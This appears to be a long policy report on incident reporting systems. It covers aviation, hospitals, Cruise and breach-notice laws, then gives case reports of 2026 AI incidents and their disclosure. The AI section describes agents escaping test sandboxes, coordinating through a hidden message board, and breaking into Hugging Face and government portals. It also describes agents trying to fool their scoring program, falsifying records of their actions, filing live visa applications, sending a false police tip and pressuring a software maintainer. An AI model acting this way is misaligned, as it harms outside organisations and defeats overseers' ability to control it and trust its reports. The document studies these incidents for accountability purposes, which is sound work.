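In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No country reported a release. Olivier Masson and about 70 colleagues (2019) compared the measurements with wind data and concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals, which Russia denied. The amounts over Europe were too low to harm health, so a government could argue that it had never been obliged to report the release.

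Outsiders detected the release and the contact points were open, but no message came. The convention set out thoroughly how reports are received but left sending them almost entirely to goodwill. The best protection against concealment is probably that radioactive material drifts and neighbouring countries measure it, so a government that hides a large release risks being found out within days.

### A confidential channel for pilots

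On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it because there was no system for sharing reports of near misses between airlines.

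The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, phone the reporter if they need more information, and remove the reporter's name before anyone else sees the account.

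A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but the FAA can still record the violation. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares the Aviation Safety Reporting System with other reporting systems to see what might suit AI. Wei and Heim write that the aviation system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success to the promise of confidentiality, the decision to have NASA run it, and the FAA's care in involving the industry from the start.

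NASA can issue warnings but cannot make anyone act on them, and nobody has measured how many accidents the warnings prevented. The reports also cannot show whether a danger is growing, since a rise may only mean that more people chose to report.

The design has also worked poorly when copied. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, which NASA also runs. Wei and Heim cite a 2022 government audit that found only 23 of about 800 railway companies taking part, and some companies left because they thought the scheme achieved nothing. Pilots had a personal reason to report, because they wanted to keep their licences. Railway workers can use their scheme only if their company joins, and the company has less to gain than pilots did.

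High reporting rates are possible. One study that Wei and Heim discuss estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, with at least ten others adding to it. It probably helps that a bird strike leaves physical evidence and that nobody gets blamed for it.

### Hospitals and the events nobody reports

Hospitals offer a rare chance to measure what a reporting system misses, because they keep patients' records whether or not anyone files a report. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review the records of a sample of elderly and disabled patients discharged in October 2008, looking for harm caused by their care. The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these cases their staff had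 reported internally.

Of 293 harmful events, staff reported 40 (about 14%) to the hospitals' own reporting systems. The hospitals investigated 28, and five led to a change in policy or practice.

Mandatory reporting did not work much better. About half the states required hospitals to report some serious events, and a companion study by the same office estimated that 12% of all the harmful events met a state's requirements. Hospitals had reported 1% of all the events, or roughly one in 12 of those the law covered. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospital's internal system, so the people responsible for telling the state often did not know about them.

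Fear of punishment, the usual explanation for this kind of silence, is part of the cause. But in the inspector general's study, 62% of the events were ones that staff did not think of as reportable. A bad reaction to a drug can look like an ordinary complication to a nurse who sees several a week. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Immunity would do little to increase reporting of the first group, because staff needed a clearer definition of harm.

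Hospitals also receive plenty of reports. Another study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. A reporting system can receive many reports of minor events and still miss most of the injuries.

The inspector general repeated the study with patients from October 2018 and found in 2025 that hospitals had captured about half of the harm. The later study counted events that hospitals had captured by any method, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements in response to even fewer.

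### Automated cars and the Cruise report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers driverless vehicles and ordinary cars whose driver-assistance system was steering and controlling speed at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day.

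NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies got five days to report serious crashes. Crashes involving driver assistance no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away, and minor crashes of driverless vehicles had to be reported only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. The core duty to report remained. NHTSA could create that duty quickly because it used an order under its investigative powers instead of a full regulation, but for the same reason the duty is easy to weaken.

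The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, so a company with poor data has less to report. A robotaxi operator records everything its vehicles do, while a carmaker may hear about a crash in a customer's car only from a complaint or a newspaper. NHTSA therefore warns against using report totals to rank companies. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

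Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had plenty of data. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise filed its one-day report on time, but both that report and the ten-day update described the collision and left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the collision. In those meetings, staff planned to show a video of the dragging without describing it, but a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing that part. Nobody from Cruise pointed it out. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from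 another government agency.

This failure is hard to place among the four steps because the report was sent and received but left out the crucial fact. A deadline could not have fixed that omission. The video meetings failed in much the same way as the messages to Captain Lord, except that Stone seems not to have understood what he was seeing, while Cruise's staff did.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because the company had misrepresented the facts. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024. Other companies probably noticed the loss of the permits and of the public's trust, which hurt Cruise far more than the fines.

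### Breach notices and identity theft

None of these systems shows directly that a reporting duty reduces harm. The best direct evidence comes from laws that require companies to tell customers when someone steals their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states copied it over the next few years. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet.

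Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

log of identity thefts in a state = state's usual level + change common to all states in that period + effects of income, population and so on + B × (1 if a law was in force, 0 if not)

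The first term removes lasting differences between states, and the second removes national trends such as the growth of online shopping. B is the remaining difference, which is attributed to the law. The laws reduced identity theft due to data breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the reduction in all identity theft would have been closer to 2%.

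That is a modest effect, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Two problems with the data would tend to hide a benefit. A customer who receives a breach notice may check her accounts, find a fraud and complain about it, which would make a useful law look harmful. National companies also often notified customers everywhere once a few states required it, which makes it harder to compare states with and without the laws. Finally, states may have passed the laws along with other measures against fraud, in which case B would include the effect of those measures.

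A later study of laws that also make companies notify the state attorney general, Kesari (2023), found a larger effect, which Wei and Heim report as a 10.1% fall in identity theft complaints. The most likely reason is that an attorney general can sue, while a customer who gets a letter can do little more than change her password. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

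These laws are closer to a corporate reporting duty than any maritime rule is. Experience with them suggests that such a duty can reduce harm by a few per cent, partly by making companies more careful beforehand, and that companies will read the exemptions closely.

### Punishment and candour

Reports can help an industry learn from its failures or help hold somebody responsible for them, and a system that is good at one tends to be worse at the other. When reports lead to fines or lawsuits, people write fewer of them and have lawyers help with the wording. Without consequences, people may write freely but find that nothing changes, as the railway companies complained.

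A simple calculation shows how strong the first effect can be. Suppose that an incident will cost a company P in fines and lost business if it comes out, that there is a chance q of the regulator finding out anyway, and that concealment adds a further penalty S. Reporting costs P for certain. Staying silent costs q × (P + S) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

S > P × (1 − q) / q

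If a regulator would discover half of all hidden incidents, the penalty for concealment has to exceed the cost of the incident itself to deter a company from hiding it. If the regulator would discover only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times that cost. An authority can raise the penalty, as prosecutors did with Cruise, or raise the chance of discovery through inspections. It can also reduce the cost of the incident, as the FAA does by granting immunity.

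Real companies don't calculate like this, as Cruise shows. Its car had injured somebody on a city street and its cameras had recorded it, so the dragging was very likely to come out whether or not Cruise reported it. The formula is more useful for comparing industries. Hospitals have the most room to stay silent, because hardly anyone outside them can tell a medical error from a bad outcome, whereas the NRC's inspectors work at nuclear plants every day and a neighbouring country can detect a radioactive cloud.

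The threat of punishment can also discourage record-keeping. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms sometimes keep fewer records of an incident if they expect a court to see them. In a survey they mention, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court. Doctors may not do what they say, however, and the inspector general's figures suggest that many would still not recognise a reportable event.

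The usual way to keep fear of punishment from discouraging reports is to have two systems. In aviation, airlines must report accidents to authorities that can act against them, while a separate confidential channel takes reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to punish, investigates accidents, and companies cooperate partly because it lets them see what the investigators have found. This division works because the line between an accident and a near miss is fairly clear in aviation, though it would be harder to draw in a hospital.

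### Wei and Heim's seven dimensions

Wei and Heim treat this trade-off as the first of seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. They drew the list from earlier research and applied it to nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Dimension | Choices | What the nine industries suggest |
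|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Regulators usually run the mandatory systems; other agencies find it easier to win trust |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
| How far the risk had developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Near misses greatly outnumber harm, and often go through the same channel |
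| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates mostly cover serious harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals need more protection than companies; full anonymity makes follow-up difficult |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Reports teach little unless somebody investigates and makes changes |

The first choice in the table, between accountability and learning, determines many of the others. An accountability system will normally be mandatory, belong to a regulator and name the company. A learning system works better with a neutral recipient and some protection for people who report.

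The case studies are most useful on the threshold for reporting, which none of the seven dimensions fully covers. If the threshold is too low, trivial reports overwhelm the staff. If it is vague, companies will argue that their case falls outside it, as carmakers did in older NHTSA defect investigations. One carmaker denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled its cars for it. Wei and Heim think two-stage reporting may suit serious AI incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later. The NRC already does this with telephone calls, and NHTSA did it with one-day and ten-day reports.

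In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that relies on reports from the public will therefore miss most of the problems consumers know about, unless companies have to pass them on. Companies, in turn, have a confusing number of places to report to. By one official count, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center has a better system for oil spills, railway accidents and many other incidents. It takes the reports itself and forwards them to the right agency.

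Wei and Heim are cautious about copying the pilots' system for AI, although it is the one other writers recommend most often. AI developers compete by keeping technical details secret, and almost none of their employees have a union that could help run a scheme, as pilots' unions do in some of the FAA's other programmes. Harm from a general-purpose AI model can also turn up in a bank or a school, where nobody is used to reporting to a common body.

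Like many studies of disaster laws, Wei and Heim's comparison started from successes, so it cannot show how often attempts to build reporting systems fail. They also did not try to weigh costs against benefits. The rail scheme, the clearest failure among their examples, was included because it copied a successful one.

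## Case reports: the AI incidents of 2026 and how they were disclosed

In 2026, AI systems made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems or sent false information to public bodies while the companies or their contractors were training and testing them. Nobody had told the systems to do this. Most were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by operating other software, such as web browsers and programming tools. The incidents caused no known deaths or injuries.

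Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the companies mostly decided for themselves what to report, when and to whom. Shipowners before 1912 had similar freedom to choose how many radio operators to carry.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype could attack software. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a way out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets, and copied four private collections of code.

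Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI responded quickly once it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. It worked out the connection and told Hugging Face the next day, then announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May, agents that should have had no contact with each other began leaving notes in a shared store of software packages. By about 26 May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in began, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

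On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they shut it down and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. Similarly, on the Californian, the officers on watch counted the rockets but the captain never grasped what they meant. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also reports that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the problem but was not using it on the tests, where its agents had the fewest restrictions.

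Besides disclosing the incident, OpenAI quarantined the prototype and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, as US Rep. Casar's office noted when it wrote to Anthropic.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also invited in METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI and the investigators released their reports together on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

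METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly a way to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

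In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. All the cases it saw were minor, but developers rely on these records to find incidents and describe them to others, so a reporting system for AI cannot assume the records are accurate. The Eastland's engineers also had a poor record of the water in their ballast tanks, but with AI there is the added problem that the agents can falsify the record themselves.

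METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgements about wording and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

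More seriously, the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had investigated and responded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but the only detailed account of why staff let the tests continue comes from OpenAI. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation.

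The week after OpenAI's first announcement in July, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the best-documented case, the Medicare breach, the agent did little damage. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, run by a government agency called Services Australia. On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the events from these documents.

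OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into the portal where another government body, Services Australia, publishes Medicare statistics, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Many accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California.

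| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | Up to 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
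| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The press reports the government's announcement | 97 |

The entries for the Signals Directorate and 22 September come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents.

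OpenAI found the Medicare breach only later, during a review of past training and testing prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The review covered "billions" of runs, so the delay is understandable, but OpenAI might never have found the breach if agents had not attacked another company first. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach was already five weeks old, and the agency would not hear about it for another seven and a half weeks.

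OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to send the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of it. It explained that it had meant to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

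The email itself was fairly candid. It said that an OpenAI model had found a weakness in the portal, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file. It added that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Cruise's crash report, by comparison, was on time but left out the most important fact.

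OpenAI sent this email to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. A check at the same time every day would have caught it within 24 hours, so either somebody overlooked it on the first day or the time of the check varied. Unlike the nuclear regulator's regional office on the morning of Three Mile Island, Services Australia had people on duty. They worked in its round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre, but OpenAI had not sent the email there.

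The news then moved slowly through the government. A weekend passed before staff began to check whether the weakness was real, although they confirmed it within two working days. Some checking was necessary, since anybody can send a tip to a public inbox. The 12 days the agency took to ask OpenAI for details are harder to explain, since the first email had offered a briefing. The documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

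The press reported the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, and possibly earlier. It therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. The government then knew for 14 days before the press reports.

Australian sites other than the portal were also involved. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had identified four agencies its models had accessed. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. By 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By then the company was reviewing its agents' activity as far back as November 2025.

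### Two cases that reporters brought out

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment in September.

In a similar case earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Reuters had spoken to unnamed employees who said they had known about it for weeks.

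A company may have good reasons to delay an announcement, such as giving the victim time to fix a weakness. Google may also have warned the three companies privately long before the newspaper called. But these two cases show that the list of known incidents depends partly on journalists and on employees willing to talk to them.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company's defence that it tests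 models before release because it does not yet know what they can do.

This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it does not explain why nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. One took place in June. In their follow-up letter, Rep. Casar and colleagues asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside testing company, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. They had asked the first question at least two weeks earlier and complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed it.

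Irregular had also tested OpenAI's models. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted OpenAI's account of one test. Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, so the model attacked the real site. When a contractor runs a test, the contractor and the developer can easily each assume that the other is watching the traffic. One contractor's mistake can also affect several developers.

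On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute revealed that agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case that Rep. Casar's office cited, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

Anthropic also published a comprehensive report on its own incidents, which Fischer and Presta cite as an example of growing self-governance among AI companies.

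In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website, some in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to practise on a dummy copy of the form, but the copy would not load, so it used the real one. This involved no hacking. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic reported the matter itself. Since it happened again in August, either nobody had noticed the May applications or nobody had fixed the cause.

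In the other case, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Unlike a break-in, a false tip can do harm without damaging a computer, because officers may spend time on it or question an innocent person. It is also hard for police to detect, because tip lines routinely receive messages from strangers.

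In its July review, Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from sealed cybersecurity tests. It seems not to have found the visa applications from May, which came from a different kind of task. Nurses in American hospitals similarly missed most harmful events because they defined harm more narrowly than the inspectors did.

### Where the time was lost

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
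|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | Unknown | By 7 September |
| Gemini, three companies | Probably July | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Claude, three organisations | At least one in June | Between 21 and 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
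| Claude, visa applications | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | October |
| Claude, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

Only three of the seven cases have a usable date in every column. In all three, discovering the event took longer than notifying those affected once it was discovered. Detection took about a week for Hugging Face, up to 54 days for Medicare and roughly two months for the false tip. The Titanic's crew took at most 35 minutes to detect their danger and send the first call, because the ship in trouble was their own. An AI developer may be unaffected when its agent damages somebody else's system.

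Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the missing dates could change the one they suggest. A company that took a long time to notify a victim has little reason to publish the date. "Discovery" is also vague. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, but some of its staff had known since May that agents were accessing the internet. If discovery is dated from when the first employee notices a problem, detection looks much faster and the response much slower.

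In its first two cases, OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so and Services Australia after at least 29 days. One possible explanation is that Hugging Face had already gone public about an intrusion, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Nobody in the Australian government was looking for the Medicare breach, so delay was much less likely to embarrass OpenAI, at least in the short run. A more innocent explanation is that Hugging Face needed to change stolen credentials at once, while the Medicare breach was almost two months old and OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first, which fits the second explanation better. Either way, the weakness in the portal remained open while the company investigated, and somebody else could have used it.

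At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia case is roughly consistent with that promise. Anthropic told the police at most about two weeks after finding the false tip, but it had taken about two months to find it.

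### How many incidents there have been

Nobody knows how often AI agents exceed their limits. The best-known annual count, from Stanford University's AI Index, rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and does not cover 2026. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, treats the increase as evidence that safeguards are falling behind, and it may be. But the index has drawn its counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries start from press reports, so the total also rises when more people use AI or journalists write more about it.

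The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that is also based on news reports. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Hazards are close to what aviation regulators call near misses. One entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), concerns newspaper tests of a health chatbot. It has almost nothing in common with 700 agents attacking a company, yet a simple total would count them equally. News-based counts also cannot include what nobody has reported, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared in either database for 97 days.

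Company reviews can find incidents that never reached the news. Anthropic found three in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. That rate is very unlikely to apply to OpenAI's training runs, because Anthropic was reviewing cybersecurity tests, in which models are supposed to attack things, and most training runs involve nothing of the kind. If it did apply, a billion of OpenAI's runs would include about 21,000 similar incidents. Three cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the review missed nothing, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

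METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR counts cases where agents clearly act against the intentions of their developers or users, and some of these would be near misses under a definition that requires harm to an outsider.

The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one, although it involved hundreds of agents in separate test runs. Anthropic's 20 visa applications are usually counted as one too, while the Australian breaches could be counted as one or six. A regulator would have to settle how to count incidents before comparing companies.

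The disclosure dates are even weaker evidence of how common incidents are. So many emerged between July and October partly because the Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search their records, and several of the incidents they found had happened before it. More incidents may well have occurred in 2026 than in 2025, since the agents were more capable and companies ran more of them, but the published cases are not enough to establish this. They come from companies that searched, found something and chose to publish it, plus a few that reporters uncovered, so a developer that never searched can appear to have had no incidents.

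### Whether these are focusing events

The incidents attracted attention. In early August, Willison created a label on his blog to track accidental cyberattacks. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called that attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. Pearlman reported that the Medicare breach dominated the headlines in Australia. This was probably more because Australians value Medicare highly than because of the stolen data, since the agent had mostly been after spending statistics.

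The case for calling the 2026 AI incidents focusing events is weakest on harm. The Titanic disaster killed about 1,500 people and Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 in 1937, while the victims of the AI incidents lost some data, staff time and trust. But a focusing event need not kill anyone. Three Mile Island injured nobody and still led to lasting rules, because people could easily imagine a worse accident at the next plant. Readers of the Hugging Face reports can just as easily imagine a worse incident with hundreds of cooperating agents.

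The timing is also a weak fit, because the public and officials did not always learn of the harm together. They nearly did with Hugging Face, where the public heard within days. But by the time Australians learned about the Medicare breach, it was three months old, OpenAI had known for at least six weeks, and some officials had known for almost two weeks. The government therefore had time to prepare its response, which a minister does not have when a ship sinks.

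It also affected what people were angry about. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) and most of the other coverage concentrated on the late notice. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the breach itself "unacceptable". The public discussed much less how long OpenAI took to find the breach, although that may have been nearly twice as long as its delay in sending the email. People find it easier to blame a company for keeping quiet than for failing to notice, so they may press harder for faster reporting than for better detection.

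When *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and other news reports appeared, the Australian government already wanted to regulate AI and was preparing legislation for 2027. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals came before the window opened, as they had with the two-operator bill. The earlier Hugging Face attack had led Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, to warn in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" for information. The Medicare disclosure gave people like Walsh a local example, which Birkland would expect campaigners to use.

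There is little polling to show whether the wider public changed its mind. In an August survey by JWS Research, which Pearlman cites, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure. The survey came before the Medicare announcement, so it cannot show the effect of that news. It came after the Hugging Face attack, but cannot show the effect of that either without an earlier survey that asked the same question. Pearlman's judgement that the Medicare breach fuelled concern about AI is plausible, but it rests on the coverage and the politicians' reactions.

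Politicians seem to have thought the public supported them, which may matter more for legislation than what the public actually believed. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the Australian government either did not expect the United States to retaliate or had decided that voters' worries made acting worthwhile anyway.

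## Legal texts: AI incident duties before and after those incidents

By the summer of 2026, some AI developers had a legal duty to report incidents, in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. None of these four laws clearly covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, mainly because each defines a reportable incident largely by its harm, and the attack did little harm.

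AI incident duties are recent. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted mandates by July 2025 to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks. The United States still has no federal equivalent.

### Two European duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and contains two reporting duties. The one in Article 55 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes it as requiring developers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. Developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's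 *Article 55*. The AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and must not alter the system in a way that spoils the evidence.

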